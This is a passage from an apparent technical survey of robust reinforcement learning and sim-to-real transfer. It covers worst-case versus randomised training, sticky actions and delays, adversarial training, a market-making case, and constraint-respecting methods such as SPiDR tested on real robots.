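Any of these schemes is compatible with a sampling guarantee, provided the final test uses fresh scenarios from a fixed distribution. Schnitzer and colleagues' verification step, for example, does not depend on how the policy was produced.

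### Worst case against average

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) compared worst-case training with domain randomisation over the same three environments. Much as in the 2020 experiments with constraints, the robust policy acted in the nominal world and learned from the lowest of three estimates of future reward. The randomised policy trained in all three environments and averaged the errors. On the two tasks used for this comparison, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, the robust policy did significantly better in unseen environments. An ordinary policy given three times as many episodes in the nominal world still did worse than the robust one.

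Worst-case weighting can't be the whole explanation, because a third version, which averaged the three estimates instead of taking the lowest, also clearly beat domain randomisation. That version differed from domain randomisation in how it collected data and where it took the average, so those details must account for some of the advantage. Comparing the lowest-estimate and average-estimate versions is a cleaner test of the weighting. Across nine tasks, averaging never did better than taking the lowest, and on the pole and pendulum its performance fell more as the test worlds moved further from the nominal one.

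The test setup also favoured worst-case training. In the main experiments, the nominal world was always at one end of the training range, and the test worlds lay beyond the other end. For example, the pendulum policy trained with arms of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and was tested on arms of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. If longer arms are harder, worst-case training puts most weight on the 1.2-metre arm, which is closest to the test lengths. Performance improved when the researchers lengthened the third training arm towards the test lengths, so the choice of scenarios mattered as well as the weighting.

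### When the pack makes the policy timid

Being cautious across three similar environments reduced performance only slightly, and on the pole and pendulum the robust policies were competitive in the nominal world. Wider packs reduced performance more. Xie and colleagues warn that a policy trained for the worst case over a large set can underperform in every environment, while a small set may leave out the real one. In Schnitzer and colleagues' drone example, a single route that is safe in strong wind is a long detour on a calm day.

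Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Sim2Act*, which trains supply-chain policies in simulators learned from data. They argue that adversarial training often makes a policy "overly timid", so that it gives up high-reward risky actions along with poor ones. Their method instead compares actions across a group of slightly altered states and favours those that beat the group's average.

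In the trading example, a single scenario can decide which policy worst-case training selects. R loses 5 in the month-long exchange closure, and the cash-heavy policy Q loses 4. Adding the closure to the pack makes worst-case training select Q, because its worst result is one point better, even though Q averages 1 a year and R averages 6.75. Training on the worst tenth of years would still select R if closures came once in a thousand years, because they would make up only 1 per cent of that tenth.

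Another remedy is to judge each policy by how far it falls short of the best achievable score in the same scenario. Xie and colleagues state this aim for parameters that a policy cannot identify. In the closure, no policy can do better than −4, so R falls short by 1. In a calm year, R earns 7 and S earns 10, so R falls short by 3, while Q falls short by about 9 if it earns 1. In a crisis, S falls short by at least 22. R therefore has the smallest worst-case shortfall, and a scenario in which every policy does equally badly does not affect the choice. This method requires extra training, because finding the best achievable score usually means training a separate policy for each scenario.

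## Experiments that disturb the execution of actions

An execution perturbation can happen at any step of an episode. Write aₜ for the action that the policy chooses at step t and ãₜ for the action that the simulator carries out. The common forms are:

| Perturbation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | ãₜ = aₜ + εₜ, where εₜ is random | The valve opens to 40 per cent instead of 50 |
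| Replacement | ãₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − α, otherwise some other action | Somebody knocks the valve |
| Repetition | ãₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς, otherwise ãₜ₋₁ | The valve sticks |
| Delay | ãₜ = aₜ₋ₖ | The signal arrives k steps late |
| Slippage | Buying costs p(1 + s) and selling earns p(1 − s), where p is the quoted price | An order goes through at a worse price |
| Partial fill | The quantity traded is φq, with φ between 0 and 1 | Only 400 of 1,000 shares sell |

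Disturbing the execution of actions can make a policy break a limit that it respects when every action succeeds. A fund that tries to sell 1,000 shares but sells only 400 still owns 600. If the price falls by 5 before the next attempt, the fund loses 3,000. This loss would not occur in a simulator that fills every order in full. A language-model agent has a similar problem when a tool call fails.

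### The Brute and sticky actions

The Arcade Learning Environment is a platform on which researchers train programs to play Atari 2600 games. Originally, almost every game on it was deterministic, so a given sequence of actions always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits this. It stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. It never learns to react to an enemy or a ball, yet in an earlier evaluation it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

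Machado and colleagues then introduced *sticky actions*. At every step, the environment repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence is therefore rarely carried out as recorded. If it changes action 20 times, the probability that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. After one late change, the Brute is probably in a situation it has never recorded, so its stored sequences are useless, whereas a policy that responds to the screen can correct the error.

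The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen. Each program trained for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
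| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62 and 96 per cent of its score, leaving out Freeway, which it could never play. DQN lost at most 11 per cent. Both programs had also trained with sticky actions, so the Brute's losses were not caused by a change between training and testing. There was no good sequence of actions for it to memorise.

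Hausknecht and Stone compared training with and without randomness in 2015. According to Machado and colleagues, networks that memorised deterministic games did much worse under several forms of mild randomness. Networks trained with some randomness performed better under it, but scored lower in the deterministic games.

How often the disturbance occurs matters. Some researchers made the program wait a random number of steps at the start of each game, but methods like the Brute still did well because everything after the start was deterministic. Domain randomisation that draws its values only once per episode may have the same weakness if the number of distinct episodes is small.

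The effect of a disturbance also depends on its form. In Q\*bert, one wrong jump sends the character off a pyramid. Replacing actions with random ones can cause that jump however good the policy is, whereas with sticky actions a careful policy can stop pressing the button before it reaches the edge. In experiments with *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and a stronger algorithm, Rainbow, but did not change which of them did better. Dopamine uses sticky actions by default.

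### Letting an adversary choose the wrong action

Sticky actions occur at random, so they may seldom hit a policy where it is weakest. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, train the policy against an adversary that tries to minimise its reward. In their *probabilistic* version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α. In their *noisy* version, the simulator always carries out a blend of the two:

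ã = (1 − α)a + αā

where ā is the adversary's action. They liken the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a constant force, such as extra weight.

An adversary can make a policy as cautious as random action replacement does, with fewer disturbances. Suppose a robot can reach its target in 10 steps along a ledge or in 14 steps by a safe path. The reward is −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. The ledge saves 4 points, so it is better only if the probability of a fall is below about 4 per cent. An adversary pushes the robot off whenever it controls the action, so the safe path becomes better once α exceeds about 0.4 per cent per step. If the simulator instead replaces the action with a random move in one of four directions, only a quarter of the replacements cause a fall, so the threshold is about 1.6 per cent.

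Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version is a special case of a robust Markov decision process, which is a robust CMDP without the constraint. Conveniently, the designer sets only α, which determines the set of possible worlds, but this set contains only worlds that some disturbance of the actions could produce. They also prove that alternating between improving the policy and strengthening the adversary converges to the best policy if the calculations are exact. They regard the method as a heuristic when it uses neural networks.

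The experiments used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, with the adversary added. The settings were tuned on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version's performance varied unpredictably with its settings. Both versions kept their Hopper settings and beat ordinary DDPG on most of the other simulated robots, with or without disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG at balancing a pole, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task.

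The better scores without disturbances suggest that the adversary not only prepared the policy for disturbances but also made it try more actions. The probabilistic version outperformed ordinary DDPG even without the random exploration that such algorithms usually need, so better exploration may account for part of the improvement.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier trained a policy against an adversary that pushed chosen parts of a simulated robot, such as its feet. The policy and the adversary learned in turn, each while the other was fixed. Like EPOpt's ranking of episodes, the adversary steers training towards the policy's worst outcomes, but it needs no list of scenarios. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the adversary learned to push in the direction the pole was already leaning.

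The researchers trained 50 policies per task with each method. On a two-legged walker, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,854, against 5,418 for ordinary training. On Half-Cheetah, a running robot, the scores were 5,444 and 5,093. Adversarial training scored slightly lower on two other robots. The adversarially trained policies generally coped better when the researchers changed mass and friction. However, the comparison policies had trained without any disturbance, so these results do not show that an adversary is better than random pushes.

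### A market maker in a hostile market

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed, random and adversarial conditions. A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell an asset and earns the difference between its two prices. The main danger is to be left with a large holding when the price moves. In their model, an offer at a distance δ from the market price fills at the rate

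λ = A·e^(−kδ)

where A measures how many orders arrive and k how quickly fills become rarer with distance. With the normal values, A = 140 and k = 1.5, an offer 0.71 from the market price fills 0.24 times per step on average. With the worst permitted values, 105 and 1.875, it fills 0.14 times. A third parameter, the drift, makes the price tend up or down.

Some policies trained with fixed parameters, others with parameters drawn at random at the start of each episode, and a third group against an adversary that could see the market maker's holding and change the parameters at every step. All then traded in the same fixed market for 100,000 episodes. The Sharpe ratio here is the mean final wealth divided by its standard deviation.

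| Training | Mean final wealth | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Random parameters | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary controls order arrivals (A) | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 |
| Adversary controls sensitivity to distance (k) | 66.9 | 12.7 | 5.27 |
| Adversary controls drift | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |
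| Fixed parameters, with a penalty on holdings | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 |

The full adversary cut the standard deviation by almost half and reduced the market maker's wealth by only 3 per cent. Nearly all the benefit came from control of the drift. Adversaries that could affect only the chance of a fill, which is the execution perturbation in this model, didn't help. Spooner and Savani explain that such an adversary makes fills as rare as possible, which doesn't teach the market maker to avoid large holdings.

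Training with random parameters made little difference. When the researchers tested policies in markets with random parameters, the variance of wealth rose by 98 per cent for those trained with fixed parameters and by 86 per cent for those trained with random ones. The comparison between random and adversarial training is confounded, however, because the random parameters stayed the same throughout an episode while the adversary could change them at every step. The last row of the table also weakens the case for an adversary, because a designer who already knows that large holdings are dangerous can get most of the benefit by penalising them in the reward.

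Later work makes the task more realistic. *Robust Market Making* (2025) lets the market maker decline to quote, and *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) adds orders that arrive in clusters and trades that move the price. In the 2026 paper, a policy counts as more robust only if it does better in the worst tenth of outcomes and there is no sign that it did so by ending with a more one-sided holding.

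### Several adversaries instead of one

A policy can overfit to its adversary, just as it can to a simulator. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind drops or changes direction. In the paper's experiments, policies trained against one adversary scored well against it but very poorly against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against three adversaries, one drawn at random for each episode, did well against both familiar and unfamiliar ones.

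The researchers also compared these methods with domain randomisation of mass and friction. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds on eight held-out tests, which changed the friction of separate parts of the robot.

| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
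| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Domain randomisation did best on two of the three robots, but it had an advantage because the test frictions were the two ends of its training range. The adversaries could only add small amounts to the robot's actions and never changed its mass or friction.

On Half-Cheetah, the policy trained with domain randomisation did far worse than the one trained without variation, averaging 3,864 against 5,659 even across the masses and frictions used in its own training. Training across the range had therefore failed to find a policy with a better average that did exist. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

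### Cases in which training without the noise did better

Half-Cheetah is not the only case. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent can prepare better for a noisy world by training in a quiet one, as a tennis player might learn indoors before playing in the wind. They rebuilt Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on small grids so that they could calculate the probability of every transition, then added random noise to those probabilities. The noise could move the game into states that the ordinary rules do not allow, so it disturbed the transitions themselves and not just the actions.

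Together with other changes, such as ghosts that teleport, this gave 60 versions of the games: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. The researchers compared agents trained and tested in the same altered game with agents tested in that game but trained in a different version, usually the noise-free one. Most agents used tabular learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state. They trained for 1,000 episodes, and each result is an average over 500 agents.

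The agents trained without noise often outperformed those trained with it. On one Pac-Man grid they did so at both noise levels, with two learning algorithms and two exploration methods. In the Pong and Breakout comparisons that Bono and colleagues highlight, they matched or beat the agents trained with noise. Agents trained with ordinary ghosts also beat agents trained with teleporting ghosts at the teleporting game. The researchers report consistent results for DQN. The differences were statistically significant, but with 500 agents in each group even a small difference would be.

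In other versions, the agents trained in the test game did better. Bono and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in exploration. When both agents had tried mostly the same actions in the same states, the agent trained elsewhere did as well or better. When they had tried different actions, the agent trained in the test game tended to do better, presumably because it had practised in situations that the other had never met. Exploration explains only part of the pattern, since the rank correlation between the difference in exploration and the gap in reward was 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong. The paper's definition of the gap implies that these correlations should be negative, so either the definition or the reported signs are probably reversed.

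Similar exploration explains why training without noise does little harm, but not why it helps. It may help because noise makes the value of an action harder to learn. These agents corrected each estimated value by 5 per cent of the latest error, so an estimate depends mainly on the last few dozen attempts. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a win worth 500 points or a death that loses 200. Its estimated value would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 56 points, however long training lasted, while a wasted step loses only 1 point. With less noise, an agent can more easily tell a good move from a slightly worse one.

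No policy can do better in the noisy game than the best policy for that game, so the indoor-training effect depends on which policies training finds. The effect might shrink with smaller corrections late in training or with noise that increases gradually, as in DORAEMON. But all real training runs are imperfect, so the effect still disproves the rule that training should always include the disturbances expected in use. A designer who adds noise should also train a policy without it and compare the two in held-out noisy scenarios.

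The effect doesn't show that policies can do without variation, because the ghosts in the "noise-free" Pac-Man already moved at random. An agent could not succeed there as the Brute did, by memorising one sequence of actions. Bono and colleagues also measured average reward, not whether a policy stayed within a limit.

### A constant delay can become a shortcut

If an action arrives k steps late, the current state no longer contains everything the policy needs, because earlier actions have yet to take effect. The usual remedy is to add these pending actions to the state. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that late actions are mathematically a special case of late observations, so methods for late observations apply to both.

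Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Execution Gap*, tested several kinds of delay on a simulated two-legged walker. Its controller, TD-MPC2, uses a learned model to predict the results of possible action sequences and picks a good one. They trained the controller five times under each of three conditions: no delay, a constant two-step delay, and random delays. The last column averages six tests, which include lost and reordered commands.

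| Training | Score with no delay | Score with a two-step delay | Score with random delays | Average over disturbed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 965 | 306 | 290 | 327 |
| Constant two-step delay | 118 | 512 | 89 | 256 |
| Random delays | 896 | 558 | 313 | 442 |

The controllers trained with a constant delay came to depend on it, and their score fell to 118 when the delay disappeared. Training with random delays lowered the undisturbed score by 7 per cent and raised the disturbed average by 35 per cent. It helped mostly with constant delays and only a little with random ones.

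Repairing the execution system helped more. Wen and colleagues had the controller send its whole planned sequence of actions, rather than only the next one, to a buffer at the motors. The buffer continued with the latest plan whenever a new command was late. With the buffer, controllers that had never trained with delays averaged 603 over the disturbed tests, though they did worse with it than without it when the delay was a constant three steps. The buffer barely changed the average of the controllers trained with random delays, and reduced the average of those trained with a constant delay from 256 to 52. Wen and colleagues suggest that the constant-delay controllers had already learned to allow for the delay, so the buffer corrected for it twice. A designer who can repair the execution system should therefore do so before training the policy.

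### Keeping to a limit when actions go wrong

None of these robot and game experiments imposed a separate safety limit. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) warns that delays can cause overshoots and broken constraints even when ordinary performance is acceptable. A CMDP can count such breaches as costs, for example when vehicles in a convoy get too close together.

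An adversary that attacks only the reward may never search for disturbances that make the policy violate a constraint. This is consistent with what Mankowitz and colleagues found when they applied the worst case only to the reward. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) uses an adversary that attacks both the reward and the constraint, and requires the policy to stay safe against the worst disturbance. Queeney and Benosman's comparison is still the best experimental evidence on constraint satisfaction. In it, policies trained against an adversary that sometimes chose the action satisfied the constraint far more often than nominally trained ones.

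Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, get some of this protection without an adversary. They add a large penalty for failure and a bonus for *entropy*, which is higher when a policy spreads its choices over more actions. A safe policy's entropy in any state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions there. The maximum is ln 4 (1.39) with four safe moves and ln 3 (1.10) beside a cliff, where only three are safe. The policy can therefore earn less of the bonus at each step along the edge, so it tends to keep its distance.

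Massiani and colleagues then use only the policy's most likely action in each state. They report that the resulting policies stayed safe under stronger action noise than in training, in small examples and on standard benchmarks. They prove that a penalty can approximate a strict constraint as closely as the designer likes, but their evidence for robustness to noise is experimental. A larger bonus keeps the policy further from the edge and makes its route longer, so the designer must decide how much performance to give up for safety.

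## From simulator to real robots

A real robot is a harder test of a policy than a second simulator, because researchers don't set its friction, battery behaviour or gear play. Researchers have tested simulator-trained policies on robots since the 1990s, but they have usually counted successes and much less often measured whether a policy stays within a limit.

### From sensor noise to randomised physics

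In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey used a real robot, the two-wheeled Khepera, 5.8 centimetres across, to compare different amounts of noise in a simulator. They built the simulator from measurements of the robot's sensors and motors, then ran it with no noise, the measured amount, or twice that amount. At each level they evolved five neural networks to avoid obstacles and five to find a lamp. They loaded the networks onto the robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

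| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and averaged over only five networks, so the individual failures are more informative. One network evolved without noise turned exactly 90 degrees at every wall and circled the simulated room for ever. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off this circuit, and because the network ignored the sensors on one side, it hit things.

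Another network, evolved with double noise, came to rely on that noise because it was present in every trial, just as Wen and colleagues' walker came to rely on a constant delay. When the robot faced the lamp, neither of its two light sensors received quite enough light to drive it forwards. In simulation, noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold, but this rarely happened on the real robot, which jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

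In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, hoping that the real world would look like one more variation. On real images the network was accurate to 1.5 centimetres, enough for a robot to grasp objects among clutter. To their knowledge, nobody had previously controlled a real robot with a deep network trained only on simulated colour images.

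*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng et al., 2018) varied the simulator's physics while training a robot arm to push a puck to a target. The resulting policies did about as well on the real arm as in simulation, while a policy trained without randomisation failed on the real arm.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) gives a clearer comparison. OpenAI trained policies with and without randomisation to turn a block in a human-like robot hand to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long or reached 50 targets. Over ten trials on the real hand, the policy trained with randomisation reached a median of 13 targets and a best of 50, compared with a median of 0 and a best of 6 for the policy trained without it. Tiboni and colleagues' results with DORAEMON on the box-pushing arm also suggest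 that randomisation helps.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI widened the randomised ranges automatically as the policy improved. To test in simulation whether the policy used its memory to adapt, OpenAI changed the physics or disabled a joint of the hand partway through a run. The next few moves took longer, then the policy returned to roughly its earlier speed. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles in about a fifth of attempts.

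### Why the average over simulators can understate the real cost

Dropping a block does little harm, so these trials needed no separate limit on cost. For robots that do have a limit, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the real cost can exceed the budget d even if training keeps the average cost across randomised simulators within it. Averaging can hide a few bad worlds, as it did for policy S and the crisis years. The simulators can also all make the same error.

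A small example shows what can happen when every simulator has the same error. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions. In every simulator, the first leads to an unsafe state 55 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, and the limit is 55. Reaching the unsafe state also earns a reward, so training picks the first action. In reality both probabilities are five points higher, so the first action breaks the limit at 60 per cent and only the second, at 55, stays within it. Giving some simulators more weight than others doesn't help, because they all have the same probabilities.

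As and colleagues bound the damage from such errors:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] × average mismatch

The *mismatch* for a given state and action is the distance between the simulated and real next states. Because both can be random, it is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the distribution of the real ones.

The bound comes from adding up small errors. If the simulated robot ends a step in a slightly different state from the real one, the future costs from those two states can differ by at most the distance between them times L, the fastest rate at which future cost changes with the robot's state. This can happen at every step, and with discounting the errors add up to γ/(1 − γ) times their average. With γ at 0.99 that factor is 99, so cost errors averaging 0.01 per step can add about 1 to the total cost.

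Ordinary domain randomisation limits only the first term. It does not keep the policy out of states where the simulators are badly wrong but predict a low cost.

### A penalty where the simulators disagree

Nobody can calculate the mismatch without data from the real robot. SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", uses the disagreement among simulators as a substitute:

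1. Draw a batch of simulated worlds, as in ordinary domain randomisation, and run the policy in each.
2. At every step, also simulate the chosen action from the same state in n other randomly drawn worlds. Use these extra results only to measure how widely they spread.
3. Calculate v, the variance of each coordinate of the predicted next state, added over all coordinates.
4. Replace the step's cost c with c + κv, where κ is a weight that the designer sets.
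5. Train on these episodes with any algorithm for constrained problems, keeping the original budget d.

Suppose four simulators place a robot's foot at 8, 10, 12 and 14 centimetres after a fast stride. The variance is 5, so the stride uses 5κ of the budget. If all four place the foot at 10 centimetres after a slow stride, the penalty is zero. A policy with a tight budget will therefore tend to walk slowly where speed makes the outcome uncertain, but it can still walk fast where the simulators agree.

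The method doesn't search for a worst-case model, so designers can add it to an existing training program with few changes. Unlike lowering d, it doesn't require the same extra caution everywhere.

### What the guarantee assumes

A proof by As and colleagues shows that a policy which meets the penalised limit in simulation also meets the real limit, provided the penalty is at least as large as the error it replaces. The proof also requires that some policy can meet the penalised limit, which is stricter than the original.

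To justify using disagreement as the penalty, they assume that the real world behaves much like the average of the simulators, that no single simulator strays far from that average, and that the predictions always spread by some minimum amount. Then, with high probability,

mismatch ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where ε limits how far the real world and each simulator may differ from the average simulator, and C₁ to C₄ barely depend on n. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves C₂ε unchanged. A designer can't learn ε from the simulators alone, since it depends on the real world.

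Other assumptions fit real robots less well. The proof assumes that future cost changes gradually with the robot's state, but for one robot in the trials, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses a threshold. The constants also depend on the number of possible states, which is infinite when joint angles vary continuously. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect the penalty to help, but no guarantee for a particular robot.

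### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies for two machines entirely in simulation. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, because extreme joint movements can make the legs strike each other. They tested each policy in five trials on the car or ten on the Go1, and trained with five random seeds per setting.

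Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real robots, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it on both. The Go1 result held with a different learning algorithm.

The extra caution did little to reduce performance. On the car, SPiDR scored better than ordinary randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. SPiDR completed every Go1 trial without a fall, whereas RAMU, the method from Queeney and Benosman, followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU had trained in a single nominal world with its default settings. As and colleagues suggest it might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation.

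On the race car, they also tried the simpler remedy of training with a lower budget. Budgets of 7.5 and 0 reduced the real cost, but not enough to meet the limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm never found a policy that complied, even in simulation.

There were few trials on the real robots. A policy that falls in one trial out of four still has a 6 per cent chance of completing ten in a row. The five seeds together gave 50 Go1 trials per setting, which is better evidence about the method than about any one policy. Five runs of the car give only a rough estimate of its average cost, because a single fast collision can make up most of the total.

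Tuning the penalty weight κ complicates the claim that SPiDR needs no real data. As and colleagues start with a weight that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then lower it on the real robot until the measured cost comes close to the budget. The first deployment can be safe without real data if the initial weight is large enough, but the final weight depends on the robot's results. The designer would therefore need fresh trials to test the policy with that weight, under the rule for held-out scenarios.

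The researchers made more comparisons in simulation, testing policies on six tasks, including a walking humanoid and a version of the race car. The test worlds differed from the training worlds in ways that training had not varied. For example, a two-legged walker was trained with varied motor strength, then tested with changes in torso length as well. SPiDR stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while nominal training and ordinary randomisation broke it. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the four standard robot-control tasks but much worse on the car.

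On three of these tasks, the researchers varied n from 1 to 128. With n = 1, there is no disagreement to measure, so the method reduces to ordinary randomisation. From n = 8 upwards, the policies stayed within budget on all three tasks, and adding more simulators had little effect on performance. Training took only slightly longer for n up to 32. Eight simulators may not be enough for a robot with many more uncertain parameters.

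### Evidence from scale

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, tests how much simulation can achieve with far more variety. Its policies, called MolmoBot, learn by imitation instead of trial and error. Scripted programs with access to the position of every simulated object produced 1.7 million successful demonstrations, and the policies learned to copy them using camera images and written instructions. The simulator varied the rooms, objects, lighting, textures, friction, camera positions and starting poses. It also added noise to the scripted programs' actions so the policies could learn to recover from small errors.

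The policies were trained without any data from real robots, although their vision-language component had already been trained on real images and text. Ai2 tested them on picking up and placing objects in four real rooms at two institutions, with 120 trials per policy. The best policy succeeded in 79.2 per cent of trials, compared with 39.2 per cent for π0.5, a leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data.

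These two policies also differ in design. In a closer comparison, Ai2 used the simulated data to train a policy with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The new policy succeeded in about 47 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent for π0. This is good evidence that varied simulated data can replace real demonstrations for such tasks. Neither comparison shows how much randomisation contributed, because both compare simulated data with real data.

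Part of MolmoBot's lead probably comes from the varied camera positions. In the kitchen, where the camera was over the robot's shoulder, as in much of π0.5's training data, MolmoBot succeeded in 21 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 19. In the bedroom, MolmoBot succeeded in 26 and π0.5 in 3.

Ai2 also varied one kind of variety at a time, testing each policy on 30 real attempts to pick up an object:

| What Ai2 increased | Effect in simulation | Effect on the real robot |
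|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, from 10,000 to 50,000 | Better | Better |
| Kinds of object, from 10 to 100 | Better | Little further gain after the first few kinds |
| Number of environments | Little change | Little change |

With so few attempts, small improvements on the real robot would be hard to detect. But variety may help only where it covers something the policy needs to handle, as with the CoinRun coin. Ai2 suggests that shape differences within a few kinds of object already prepare a policy for grasping.

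Opening doors went much worse. A policy trained only for doors succeeded in 78 per cent of simulated attempts but in two of nine real ones. The robot had hardware faults in five of the nine, so the policy wasn't responsible for every failure. Two of the three doors had their handles on the right, which was rare in the training data, and the robot grasped those handles in only one of six attempts. More demonstrations with such handles might improve the grasping.

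### Physics missing from every scenario

As with the robotic fish, randomising a simulator's parameters cannot add physics missing from its equations. If the equations have no term for sliding tyres, the tyres grip in every simulated world, no matter how widely the designer varies the car's mass and throttle.

As and colleagues tested this case in simulation. Their training worlds used a simple car model that ignores the forces between tyre and ground, while their test world included those forces and a detailed motor model. They widened the training range of the throttle parameter in stages, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation broke the limit in the test world at every range.

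SPiDR was the only method tested that met the limit there. Its simulators didn't model tyre forces either, but their predictions probably differed most for fast driving, which is also where tyre forces matter most. If so, the penalty protected against the missing physics by coincidence. It would not have helped with Feldt's landing software, because every simulator would have predicted a gentle landing.

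Theoretical guarantees usually exclude this problem by assuming that the real world is one of the simulators in the set, as *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) does. SPiDR's assumptions are looser, since the real world only has to be close to the average simulator, but they still fail if the real robot can reach a state that no simulator predicts.

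Some physics is left out of training because it is hard to simulate. Ai2 limited MolmoBot to rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, excluding soft materials and tasks that depend on complicated contact. A policy trained this way may be able to handle a cloth or a cable, but its training gives no reason to expect that it will.

### What only real trials reveal

Simulated scores sometimes don't show which of two designs will work better on a real robot. *MolmoB0T* compares policies that command each joint to move to a stated angle with policies that command a change from the current angle. The two did about equally well in simulation, but the first did much better on the real arm.

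*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) explains why data from a real system's normal operation may not be enough to correct its simulator. It gives the example of a shop that sells out of a product every day. The shop's records show that everything on the shelf sold, but not how much of a larger order would have sold. If the shop keeps correcting its simulator from those records, its estimate of sales from larger orders stays at its old value, even if demand has doubled.

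Parikh and colleagues prove that the total loss from such a blind spot can grow with the square of time. If the neglected option improves by the same amount every day, the loss on day 100 is 100 times the loss on day 1, and the total over 100 days is 5,050 times the loss on day 1. Correcting the simulator more often doesn't help, because the new data never include the neglected option.

The same reasoning applies to a cautious robot, though the paper does not study one. A race car that SPiDR has taught to drive slowly produces data only about slow driving, which can't be used to check whether the simulator is right about fast corners. The policy may therefore stay too slow permanently, or break its limit the first time a task requires speed.

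An earlier version of the paper, *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (2026), separates two sources of simulator error. The first is a shift between the conditions in which the operator calibrated the simulator and those in which the policy runs, which randomised experiments in the real system can identify. The second is the form of the model, and further interaction does not reduce the error it causes. For the race car, experiments could correct a friction coefficient that has changed since calibration, but if the model had no tyre forces, the designer would have to add them before it could represent a skid.

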